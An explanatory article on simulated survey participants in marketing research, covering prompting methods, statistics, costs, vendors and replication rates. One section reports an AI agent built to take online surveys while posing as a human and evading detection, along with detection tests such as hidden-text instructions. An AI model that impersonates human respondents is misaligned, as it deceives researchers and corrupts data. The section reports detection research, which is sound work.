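# Simulated participants in marketing and media-effects research: savings, validity and the tests they would need to pass

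## What is a simulated participant, and how does a simulated study run?

A simulated participant is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that a researcher prompts to answer a study as a person would. Researchers also call it a synthetic respondent, and a group of them a silicon sample. Marketing and media researchers are interested in simulated participants because much of their work involves questioning members of the public, who take time to find and expect payment. Several companies now sell access to simulated panels, and since 2022 a growing number of academic studies have compared such panels with the people they are meant to represent.

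### What researchers ask human participants

A human subject pool is the set of people a researcher can recruit, such as students, members of online panels, and crowdworkers who take paid tasks on platforms like Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Marketing and media researchers recruit them mainly for four kinds of study.

In a message experiment, different people see different versions of a message and the researcher compares their reactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (Yeykelis, Pichai and colleagues, 2024) describes one in which 102 participants saw a print advert for two cameras. Some read that a university had helped to develop camera A, and others that it had helped with camera B. Participants tended to prefer the camera the university had helped to develop.

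A product concept test describes a product that may not exist yet, such as toothpaste in chewable tablets, and asks people how likely they would be to buy it, which is called their purchase intent. In a conjoint study, people choose repeatedly between products with different features and prices, such as a coffee machine with a milk frother at £120 and a plainer one at £80. An analyst can work out from many such choices how much the frother is worth to buyers. A brand survey asks how people see brands already on sale, such as how alike they find Volvo and BMW.

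All four produce a file of answers with one row per person, which a language model can fill in. Studies of what people physically do are harder to imitate. Yeykelis and colleagues left out experiments that relied on eye-tracking or on later real-life purchases.

### One advert test, without the people

Suppose a kettle maker has two adverts with the same photograph and price. One headline reads "Boils in 90 seconds" and the other "Cuts £30 a year off your electricity bill". To test them on people, the firm would recruit 200 adults, randomly assign 100 to see each advert, and ask "How likely are you to buy this kettle?" on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). An ordered answer scale like this is called a Likert scale.

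The simulated study uses the same design but replaces the adults with simulated ones. The researcher first specifies a sample of 200 adults, half of them women, with ages and incomes in the same proportions as among real kettle buyers. Software then writes a persona for each one, a short description that goes at the start of the prompt: "You are a 52-year-old woman. You live in Leeds and work as a school administrator. Your household income is £41,000." One of the two adverts comes next, as an image if the model accepts images, followed by the question with its original wording and scale.

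The software sends the model a separate request, or call, for each persona, with no information from the other calls, and gets one answer back. It stores each answer with its persona and advert version, and the researcher runs the same statistical test she would have run on human answers.

Yeykelis and colleagues followed this procedure for 45 studies from the *Journal of Marketing*, with 19,447 simulated participants in all. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. They matched the size and make-up of each published sample and repeated the original statistical analyses. They kept titles, authors and journal names out of the prompts because the model might repeat a paper's finding if the paper was in its training data. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0.7, but the simulated answers to some questions still varied less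 than the human ones.

That lack of variety points to a weakness in the one-call-per-person step. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model that answered call by call failed to reproduce the spread of human answers. When asked in a single call to describe the spread, the same model correctly gave 70 per cent for one option and 30 for the other. The paper's proposed remedy is to vary the order of the options and the wording of the question from call to call. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that avoids asking for a number. The model replies in free text, and software places the reply on the Likert scale by measuring how close its meaning is to a set of reference statements.

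In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish researchers who treat simulated answers as interchangeable with human ones from those who use them only to decide which study to run on people. Others combine many simulated answers with a small human sample and correct for the difference between the two.

### Reading the result

Suppose the 200 answers come back with these averages:

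| | "Boils in 90 seconds" | "Cuts £30 a year" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| 40 and over | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The bottom row shows a main effect, which is the average change that one factor makes to the outcome. Here, the headline adds 0.4 points. The rows above it show an interaction, which means that the headline's effect depends on a second factor, age. The headline adds nothing among under-40s and 0.8 points among older people. A firm that sells mostly to students would overestimate the headline's effect on its customers if it looked only at the main effect.

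Whether 0.4 is a large difference depends on how widely answers vary. An effect size expresses the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, so a difference of 0.4 points is an effect size of 0.4 if the standard deviation is 1 point and 0.2 if it is 2 points. If simulated answers bunch together with a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same difference becomes an effect size of 0.8, although neither headline has become more persuasive. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) avoids a distortion of this kind when comparing simulated averages with human ones by dividing by the human standard deviation alone.

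The *p* value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two headlines really worked equally well. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when *p* falls below 0.05. With 100 people per headline and a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.4 gives a *p* of about 0.005. With 20 people per headline, the same gap gives a *p* of about 0.2, which is not significant. A study like this one needs four times as many people to detect an interaction as to detect a main effect of the same size.

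This reasoning doesn't hold for simulated participants, because adding more costs almost nothing. With 50,000 calls per headline, even a gap of 0.02 points would be statistically significant. That result would be good evidence about the model's answers, but it would give no reason to think people share them.

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1. If four people answer 1, 2, 4 and 5, and their simulated counterparts answer 2, 3, 3 and 4, the correlation is about 0.89. The simulation gets the order nearly right but makes the extreme answers too mild. Peng and colleagues take one question at a time and correlate across people, which tests whether the simulation captures differences between people. Correlating across questions for a single person is an easier test, because some statements are popular with nearly everybody.

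Test-retest reliability is how closely people reproduce their own answers when a researcher asks the same questions again, often two weeks later. If people give the same answer 80 per cent of the time, nobody should expect a simulation to match their answers more than about 80 per cent of the time. A simulation that matches 68 per cent would then score 0.85, which is 68 divided by 80. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) in *Synthetic Personalities*, Park and colleagues scored the simulated people in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024) this way. A published "85 per cent" in this field may therefore mean 85 per cent of human consistency, which in this example is 68 matching answers in 100.

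### How much the prompt contains about the person

The Leeds administrator is a middling sort of persona. The kettle maker could have used less detail, or far more.

Without a persona, the prompt contains only the advert and the question. All 100 calls for a given headline are identical, so the answers differ only through randomness. This provides a useful baseline for testing whether adding a persona improves the results.

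A demographic persona lists facts such as age, sex and income. It represents a type of person rather than a specific individual. Peng and colleagues used fourteen demographic facts, including region, religion, household size and political party.

A digital twin represents one real individual. Peng and colleagues built theirs by putting each person's answers to more than 500 questions into the prompt, about 128,000 characters covering personality tests, reasoning problems and a pricing study. The questionnaires took participants 145 minutes on average. Park and colleagues used transcripts of two-hour interviews instead. A company might already have suitable data from its loyalty scheme and repeat surveys. Kinzinger and Hartmann tested this use of existing data on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey with more than 900 question-and-answer pairs per respondent in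 its 2023 wave. They point out that analysts can combine twins into any market segment afterwards, but cannot break a demographic persona down into individuals.

Twins cost more, though, and still require human participants. The kettle maker would need answers from 200 real people before it could simulate any of them. The extra detail is also not reliably worth the cost. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were no more accurate on individual answers than the fourteen-fact personas, though somewhat better at ranking people.

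### Why a model might answer like a person

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) that could come next. After "Can you come", "home" is likely and "bananas" is not, but after "Can you eat" the order reverses. The example comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon samples. A persona works the same way. The model trained on text by huge numbers of people, and what they wrote about money or politics tends to vary with their age, income and background. A prompt that describes a pensioner on a tight budget should therefore make the model more likely to produce what such pensioners say. Argyle and colleagues assume that a model contains many distributions of answers and that the right context selects the one that belongs to a given group.

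This can fail in several ways. People who write online are not a fair sample of people who buy kettles, and the training text stops at some date. AI companies also train their models further to make them useful assistants, and Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Binz and colleagues in which this extra training made models of several families less like people. Hullman and colleagues also worry that a model may match a famous experiment only because it memorised the result from its training text. Argyle and colleagues wrote that their assumption does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual, as a digital twin is meant to do.

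### The first silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues, political and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, posted their paper in September 2022 and published it in *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that continued a text rather than holding a conversation. For each real respondent in several large American surveys, including the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, they wrote a first-person backstory ("Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative") and had GPT-3 complete it with an answer.

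Their method also dealt with the unrepresentative internet. The share of a population that gives answer *V* is

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B),$$

where *B* stands for a backstory. The model supplies the first term, how people with that backstory answer. The second, how common the backstory is, comes from a representative survey. Say 70 per cent of older buyers and 40 per cent of younger ones prefer the savings headline. If 40 per cent of real buyers are older, the headline wins with 52 per cent. If the model, left to itself, speaks as an older buyer only 20 per cent of the time, the headline loses with 46. Of course, the correction helps only if the model has the 70 and the 40 right.

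In one test, GPT-3 and human respondents each listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats, and 2,873 people judged the lists without being told who had written them. They judged 61.7 per cent of the human lists and 61.2 per cent of GPT-3's to be human work. The result is striking, but it concerns American party stereotypes, which are widely discussed online, and it is weak evidence about consumer products such as kettles. Argyle and colleagues limited their claim to US politics, where they thought researchers could explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for a human one. They also declined to set numerical pass marks, because the right statistics would vary with the data and the discipline.

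*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) reports that their paper had more than 1,300 citations by September 2025. The 2025 paper also compared many ways of setting up a silicon sample against a benchmark in which one half of the human data predicted the other. The set-ups that most often beat the benchmark were mostly those with little or no demographic information in the prompt, which is an awkward finding for the whole approach.

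### From method to industry

Marketing academics initially proposed silicon samples mostly for early work such as pretests and pilot studies, but investors have been bolder. John Horton makes the commercial argument in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI as a tool for market research* that firms should consider simulating the effects of their decisions before making them.

The best-funded vendor of digital twins is Simile, which Stanford researchers founded on the interview method of Park and colleagues. In February 2026 it raised $100 million in a round led by Index Ventures, with money from the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy (SiliconANGLE, *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding*, 2026). Less than six months later it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) lists as clients Deloitte,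 the finance app Wealthfront and the pharmacy chain CVS, which used 400,000 twins in autumn 2025 to work out how to get patients to take their medicine.

The accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent is Simile's own claim, and such figures mean little without a baseline. Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as one minus the average error as a share of the scale's length, and purely random answers scored 63 per cent.

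Its rival Aaru builds simulated populations quickly from public and licensed data instead of long interviews. Peng and colleagues cite a TechCrunch report of December 2025 that gave it a "headline valuation" of $1 billion, and Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site about the boom in AI simulation, gives a figure close to that. According to Huxiu, Aaru reproduced a complex survey by the accounting firm EY in a day, with results close to the original. It also got the 2024 American election wrong, which was a stronger test because nobody could have known the result beforehand.

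Established pollsters have moved more cautiously. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) describes a partnership with Simile that used in-depth interviews with about 1,000 Gallup panel members to build simulated respondents. Early results were best on questions close to the interview topics and good enough for Gallup to continue. Gallup is now measuring how fast accuracy drops as questions move away from those topics and as the interviews age. It has ruled out using simulated answers in its published population estimates.

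## How much money and time do simulated participants save?

The largest published saving comes from Yeykelis and colleagues, who repeated 45 *Journal of Marketing* studies with 19,447 simulated participants. They put the total cost at tens of dollars and the running time at a few hours, once they had settled how to write the prompts. They estimate that the original human studies, by 47 researchers, cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars (millions with salaries) and took months or years. The lead author, Leo Yeykelis, works for Viewpoints AI, a company that sells such tests.

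The two sides of this comparison don't cover the same work. The human side includes salaries and the wait for publication, while the simulated side covers little more than the model calls. Anyone repeating the studies on people could also reuse the original hypotheses, adverts and questions, so a fairer human figure is the cost of recruiting 19,447 people again. At the panel prices worked out below, that is about $28,000 if each survey takes five minutes, which is still several hundred times the cost of the simulation. Yeykelis and colleagues add that, on one estimate, a replication needs 16 times the original sample to have a good chance of detecting the original effect. That would raise the human cost above $400,000, but it only partly strengthens the case for simulation, because extra simulated participants add much less information than extra people do.

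An interview by hugobowne, *How Colgate Replaced a $50k Survey with 8 Prompts*, gives no breakdown of the $50,000 in its title. A research agency's bill usually covers design, analysis and a presentation as well as the interviews, and a simulated panel removes only the cost of the interviews. The interviewee, Thomas Wiecki, leads PyMC Labs, which did the work with Colgate-Palmolive and is now launching an advert-testing product.

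### A 400-person advert test, costed both ways

Take the two kettle adverts again, with 200 people per headline and a survey that lasts five minutes.

Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a minimum reward of $8 an hour and recommends $12. Companies pay a fee of 42.857 per cent on top of the reward, and universities and non-profits pay 33.3 per cent. At $12 an hour, 400 people who each complete a five-minute interview earn $1 each, or $400 in total. The fee for a company is $171, which brings the total to $571, or $1.43 per completed interview. A sample that matches the make-up of the national population costs nothing extra.

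Model companies charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. Suppose each answer takes 2,000 input tokens, for the persona, the question and the advert with its photograph, and 500 output tokens. The output includes the reasoning that current models often write before they answer, which the customer also pays for. The input then costs 1.6 cents and the output 2 cents, so one answer costs 3.6 cents and 400 answers cost $14.40.

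| Source of the answers | One answer | 400 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, company rate | $1.43 | $571 |
| Prolific, university rate | $1.33 | $533 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.036 | $14.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.009 | $3.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.0045 | $1.80 |

Anthropic also halves its prices for large batches of requests that don't need an immediate reply.

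Human participants cost 40 times as much as the most expensive of these models and over 300 times as much as the cheapest, but the firm saves less than $600. If a researcher costs the firm $60 an hour, that is a little over nine hours of her time, which she could easily spend writing prompts and finding out why half the personas gave the same answer. The firm also saves less time than "months or years". The model calls can run in parallel and finish in minutes, but a large online panel may well supply 400 ordinary adults within a day or two.

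Simulation saves more money when the target audience is hard to recruit. A company may have to screen for an unusual audience, and Prolific pays people a small sum even when the screening questions rule them out. If one adult in 20 qualifies, the company must screen 8,000 people to find 400. At an assumed 10 cents for each of the 7,600 it turns away, it would pay $760 before fees, nearly twice what it pays the people it wanted. Some audiences also expect more money. Prolific warns researchers of this and shows them during study setup how their offer compares with what the target audience usually sees. If senior managers wanted $150 an hour, the same five-minute test would cost about $7,100. Simulating 400 finance directors costs the same $14.40 as simulating 400 kettle buyers, but the model may not know how finance directors would answer.

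### Costs missing from the headline figures

The most important omission is the human data a firm needs to judge whether the simulation is believable. Besides its eight prompts, Colgate already had survey results for 57 products, each from 150 to 400 real people, according to hugobowne. Collecting those answers again at the Prolific rate above would cost about $12,000 to $33,000.

A firm can spread this cost over several tests. Suppose the kettle maker simulates tests of ten pairs of adverts a year and repeats two of them on people as a check. Ten human tests would cost $5,714, whereas ten simulated tests plus the two human checks would cost about $1,290. The checks reduce the saving from 97 per cent to 77 per cent. A firm that runs only one test and checks it on people saves nothing.

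With digital twins, most of the cost comes before the first test. At Prolific's recommended rate, the 145 minutes of questionnaires that Peng and colleagues used would cost a company $41 per person, or about $16,600 for 400 people, as much as 29 five-minute advert tests on the same number of people. The prompts are also longer, at 128,000 characters or roughly 32,000 tokens per twin, so a test on 400 twins costs about $117 with Claude Fable 5.2 instead of $14.40. At these prices, twins become cheaper than human participants after about 37 tests, assuming that the participants' old answers stay relevant that long and that the firm never checks the twins' answers against those of real people. Caching, which stores the repeated part of the prompt with the model company, would reduce the number of tests needed, since Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread it.

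A firm that has validated its simulated panel on one model has to do so again when it moves to another, and may not get the same result. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the best results in the Colgate work, and hugobowne already describes both as mid-tier. Some firms fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, but OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, and existing fine-tuned models will work only until it retires the models underneath them. Validating again need not be expensive if the firm has kept its old human results. Rerunning ten past tests, each with two adverts and 400 simulated participants, costs about $144 on a new model. The firm should keep the human results off the internet so that they don't end up in later models' training data.

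### What speed makes possible

Yeykelis and colleagues describe designers who propose, test and choose between messages during a one-hour meeting. The designers could try messages such as health announcements, television adverts and social media posts on different age groups or in different countries. For the kettle maker, testing twenty headlines on 200 simulated readers each would cost $144, compared with $5,714 for human readers. The speed matters more than the money here, because the team can use the results of one round to plan the next. If "Cuts £30 a year" does well, the team might try "Cuts £60 every two years" five minutes later.

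Speed also makes it easier to vary the advert itself, which researchers call stimulus sampling. Media researchers take care over how many people they recruit but very often test an idea on a single example. If the savings headline beats the speed headline, the reason may be something peculiar to those two lines, which researchers can discover only by testing more headlines, not by recruiting more people. People shown twenty headlines get tired, and their reaction to one affects their reaction to the next, whereas a model can see each in a fresh call.

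Yeykelis and colleagues tried this on the camera study in which people preferred the product that a university had helped to develop. The simulated participants also had this preference when they saw new photographs of cameras. The researchers then wrote adverts for seven other products, and the preference reappeared for tax software and espresso machines but not for washing machines, skin balms, a video game, muscle stimulators or a self-improvement app. They did not test these adverts on people, who might not show the same pattern. Still, the results give marketers a reason to test washing machines on people before assuming that a university's name will sell them. Recruiting 102 people for each of the seven products would have cost a company only about $1,000, so the larger saving probably lay in making the adverts and organising seven studies.

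A more modest use is piloting a questionnaire. A simulated run can show that a question lacks an obvious answer option, or that every participant rates the product 5, so the scale can't distinguish between two versions. A pilot on 30 people costs about $43, so again simulation mostly saves time. It can't replace the human pilot entirely, since people misread questions in ways a language model probably won't.

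Some tests are awkward to run on real customers. MIT Sloan gives the example of Anthropic, which tested a pricing change for its Claude Code programming tool in 2026. News of the test spread on social media, developers objected, and the company backed down. A simulated test would have stayed private, though nobody knows whether it would have predicted the anger. John Horton suggests getting informal answers from a model first and refining them later with formal research.

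### The condition of human panels

The comparison so far has assumed that 400 completed surveys come from 400 attentive people. MIT Sloan reports Horton as saying that response rates have fallen sharply and quality is declining.

Some of the trouble with online data collection is fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the researcher Leib Litman found a global trade in filling out surveys for money, with people buying and selling Mechanical Turk worker accounts on Facebook. Many apparent bots turned out to be people abroad who spoke little English.

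The newer worry is that language models are taking surveys meant for people. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent that completes online surveys on its own, in effect a simulated participant posing as a human one. In his abstract, reproduced in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume "a coherent response is a human response". The agent kept up a consistent persona, remembered its earlier answers and evaded nearly all existing detection methods, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Each response cost five cents, against a reward of $1, so others have an obvious motive to use such agents.

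Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey is much easier than staying undetected in a panel. Platforms such as Prolific keep long-term records of each member's behaviour and devices, and Westwood did not test his agent against those. They also criticise him for withholding his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company. A Prolific-funded study supports their view. Its detector flagged under 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake and had not let outsiders examine the detector.

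Better evidence came in October 2026 from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave twelve detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, and kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. These included typing rhythm and instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. Only 2.4 per cent of the people tested in person failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, 19.6 per cent on the Qualtrics panel and 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in text.

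One specially built agent passed the tests it faced, but its designer knew them all in advance. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per run to earn $1. For now, that weakens the five-cent argument on well-run platforms, though the cost of running such agents could fall quickly.

None of this catches a person who does the survey herself but asks a chatbot to write the longer answers. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45 per cent of participants tried to copy or paste at an open-ended question. This doesn't prove that they used a chatbot, but the figure is far above the 6 per cent who failed the tests on the same platform. It suggests that written comments are the least trustworthy part of a human panel's responses.

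Discarding bad responses makes human participants somewhat more expensive. To end up with 400 who pass all five tests, a firm would need to recruit about 426 at Prolific's failure rate or 498 at the Qualtrics panel's. This barely changes the savings from a $14 simulation, but bad responses are a more serious problem for validation. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and the average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk, against 0.86 in person. After they removed the responses that failed the tests, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, no longer significantly different from the in-person one. A simulated panel checked against the uncleaned data could have looked accurate partly because other language models had supplied some of the "human" answers, so a firm that buys human data to check a simulation should pay extra for respondents it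 can verify.

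## Do simulated participants reproduce published experiments on marketing messages?

Simulated participants reproduce about three quarters of published main effects in both marketing and neighbouring fields. They also produce significant effects in at least half of the cases where human participants showed none. A firm that relied on them would identify most of the adverts that work, but would also wrongly select a larger number that don't.

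### 133 findings from one marketing journal

Yeykelis and colleagues went through every article in the *Journal of Marketing* from January 2023 to May 2024 and found 69 papers containing 210 studies. They kept only true experiments, in which the researchers controlled what each participant saw, and only those whose original adverts, packages and questions were available. They also excluded studies of physical behaviour, which left 45 studies from 14 papers, and repeated these with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The papers covered questions such as whether people pay more for food in plain packaging, how they respond to oddly spelled brand names, and whether rating a service worker before tipping lowers the tip.

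The 45 studies contain 133 findings, each the effect on one outcome of either a single factor (a main effect) or an interaction between factors. Yeykelis and colleagues counted a significant finding as reproduced if the simulated result was also significant (*p* below 0.05) and pointed the same way, and a non-significant finding as reproduced if the simulated result was also non-significant. By this test, the simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76 per cent) but only 6 of 22 interactions (27 per cent).

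| *p* value in the human study | Findings | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | 65 | 54 (83%) |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 15 | 8 (53%) |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| 0.03 to 0.05 | 9 | 5 (56%) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Above 0.5 | 11 | 6 (55%) |

The simulation reproduced findings most often when the human evidence was strongest. It reproduced only 21 of the 37 findings with a human *p* value between 0.001 and 0.05. It also reproduced large effects more often than small ones.

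### What the 76 per cent contains

The simulation reproduced 75 of the 102 significant findings in the first four rows of the table (74 per cent) and 15 of the 31 non-significant findings in the last three (48 per cent). The gap is wider for main effects alone, where the simulation reproduced 73 of 87 significant findings (84 per cent) and 11 of 24 non-significant ones (46 per cent). The headline figure averages the two rates, and it is high partly because journals mostly publish significant results. If half of the 111 main effects had been non-significant, the same rates would have given about 65 per cent.

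The paper's coding also slightly overstates how many findings the simulation reproduced. In one study of how companies calm angry customers on social media, an interaction had a *p* of 0.096 among people and below 0.001 in the simulation. This should count as a failure, because the simulation found an effect and the human study did not. The paper's full list of results counts it as reproduced, but counts two other findings with the same pattern (human *p* values of 0.09 and 0.06) as failures. Correcting the entry lowers the number reproduced to 14 of 31 non-significant findings and 5 of 22 interactions. The list counts two further findings as reproduced even though their simulated answers varied too little to give a meaningful *p* value.

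Four other entries are listed as failures even though people and simulated participants both showed significant effects. Under the paper's rule, this should happen only when the effects are in opposite directions, but Yeykelis and colleagues write that the direction of the effect never differed between the two methods.

After the correction, the simulation produced a significant effect for 17 of the 31 findings where people had shown none. Seven of the 17 come from the packaging paper, where the simulated participants showed significant differences on all seven outcomes for which people had not. Without that paper the rate falls from 55 per cent to 42 per cent (10 of 24), still about eight times the 5 per cent that a significance test is supposed to allow when there is no effect.

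### A hundred headlines

Suppose the kettle maker tests 100 new headlines against its current one, and 20 of them are better. If the simulation detects 74 per cent of real effects and wrongly reports an effect in 52 per cent of the other cases (by the paper's own coding), it will pick out about 15 of the 20 better headlines and about 41 of the other 80. The comparison with human participants below assumes a conventional test, with enough people to detect 80 per cent of real effects and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent.

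| Participants | Real winners found (of 20) | False winners (of 80) | Share of apparent winners that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 15 | 41 | 27% |
| Human | 16 | 4 | 80% |

Before the test, each headline had a 20 per cent chance of being better than the current one. A significant simulated result raises that chance to only 27 per cent, and a non-significant result lowers it to 11 per cent, so the firm learns a little more from non-significant results. If 50 of the 100 headlines were really better, rather than 20, 59 per cent of those with a significant result would be better than the current one.

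When a human study found no significant effect, it may have been too small to detect a real one. If so, the simulation was right and the calculation above is too harsh. But small samples can't explain every disagreement. The simulation showed a significant effect in five of the 11 findings with human *p* values above 0.5, and each of those studies had between 424 and 851 participants, which would probably have been enough to reveal any commercially important effect.

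### Comparison with human replications

Yeykelis and colleagues argue that simulated replications match human ones and may beat them. Many published findings fail when researchers repeat the study on new people. The Open Science Collaboration, a large project that repeated psychology experiments, replicated 39 per cent of them. Yeykelis and colleagues also cite replications in which two of ten influential findings on sensory marketing and six of ten experiments in operations management held up.

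These rates measure different things, however. Repeating a study on new people tests whether an effect exists, so a false finding should fail to replicate. A simulation that reproduced every published finding, true or false, would score 100 per cent for agreement with the literature but would be useless for finding out which results to believe. If only 50 of 100 published findings are true, a simulation that reproduces 74 of the 100 must reproduce at least 24 false ones.

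A model could agree with a false finding because the finding sounds plausible. Suppose a researcher believes that blue packaging makes yoghurt taste colder, tests 60 students and gets a *p* of 0.04 by luck. The model's training text includes many remarks about blue being a cold colour, so its simulated participants may well rate the blue pot as colder. That agreement would come from a common association between blue and cold, and would add no evidence about what shoppers taste.

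Two small studies tested this directly, with conflicting results. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project in which many laboratories repeated well-known psychology studies. Nine had held up with new people and five had not. One that held up found that people are more willing to travel 20 minutes for a $20 discount when the item costs $30 than when it costs $250. The researchers collected 1,000 answers per experimental condition from each of four models. At a temperature of 1.0, the small open model Llama 3 8B reproduced only half of the findings that had held up, but none of those that had failed, which counts against the worry that models simply repeat the researchers' hypothesis. GPT-4o did worse at the same temperature, as only 40 per cent of the findings it reproduced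 had held up with people.

Wong and Maier, in *Human vs. Large Language Model-Based Sampling*, also used Many Labs 2 and added personas that included personality traits. Their simulated samples matched the human replication for 55.6 per cent of the findings that had replicated, but only 14.3 per cent of those that had not. These are pilot results, and neither test is conclusive, because one included five failed replications and the other a handful.

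Yeykelis and colleagues reply that the human studies may be at fault. Samples of people can be unrepresentative, and online data can be poor, as the trouble with Mechanical Turk shows. They suggest that more inclusive simulated samples might make AI "a more deserving gold standard". The criticism of human data is fair, but the conclusion doesn't follow. They acknowledge that models learn from text with the same biases, and when two flawed sources disagree, researchers need a third, such as a larger human study or sales figures, to decide between them. Their more modest proposal is better. Since researchers can't repeat every study on people, they could start with the ones the simulation failed to reproduce.

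Interactions are harder for the simulation to reproduce. Yeykelis and colleagues conclude that their 27 per cent success rate for interactions is no worse than replication with people, citing an estimate of 37 per cent for interactions in journals on organisations. But four of their six successes are findings where people showed no significant interaction, and the simulation reproduced two of the 15 interactions that were significant among people. A firm that wants to know whether a headline works better on older buyers is asking about an interaction, so it has little reason to trust a simulated answer.

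### Twenty versions of the camera advert

Yeykelis and colleagues ran 20 variations of the camera study to see when the preference for the university's product would disappear. Nine of these changed the photographs or the product, with the mixed results described earlier.

Five variations changed the setting. In four, the prompt told the simulated participants that a researcher had approached them in a shopping mall, that one had approached them on a university quad, that they had answered an advert on Reddit, or that they were sitting in a laboratory with a one-way mirror. The fifth removed a lottery in which participants could win the camera. The preference appeared in all five, but without the lottery it depended on camera B, which 82 per cent chose when it carried the university's name, compared with 47 per cent for camera A when that camera carried the name.

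Changing the participants made more difference. Simulated participants aged 18 to 22 generally preferred camera B regardless of the university, while older people and residents of the rural Deep South generally preferred camera A. According to the paper's text, the effect appeared among photography experts, but according to its summary table it didn't. The two variations that changed the question also failed to reproduce the effect. The simulated participants favoured camera B throughout when the camera was a gift for a son or daughter, and the university's name helped only camera A when it was a gift for their parents.

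Yeykelis and colleagues suggest that older people may have worried about operating a complicated camera. Alternatively, personas of similar ages may answer so alike that a fixed preference for camera B hides any effect of the advert. They tested none of the 20 variations on new people, though testing 100 real people aged 18 to 22 would have cost a company about $150 at the Prolific rate. The stable results across settings are also weak evidence, because a sentence about a mirror changes one line of the prompt, whereas real mall shoppers and Reddit users differ in age, income and much else.

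### Larger tests in psychology and management

The same strengths and weaknesses appear in a much larger set of experiments. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025), Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 to repeat 156 experiments from five psychology and management journals. In each original experiment, people read about an invented situation and said how they would react.

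| | Yeykelis and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main effects reproduced | 76% | 73–81% |
| Interactions reproduced | 27% | 46–63% |
| Significant simulated effect where people showed none | 55% | 68–83% |

The range in the right-hand column covers the three models. At these rates, the firm with 100 headlines would do no better than chance, because 18 to 23 per cent of its apparent winners would be good, compared with 20 per cent of all its headlines.

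Cui and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra significant results. Simulated data may be less noisy than human data and so reveal weak effects that human studies miss, or the model may be producing effects that don't exist. Results from an early version of the paper, which tested only GPT-4, count against the first explanation. GPT-4's confidence intervals (the ranges of effect sizes that the data leave plausible) were narrower than the human ones for 97 per cent of the 499 main effects compared, but only 19 per cent of GPT-4's intervals contained the effect found in the original study. If GPT-4 were measuring the same effects with less noise, its intervals should have contained the human result far more often, even allowing for error in the human studies. The narrow intervals are mostly precise estimates of GPT-4's own responses.

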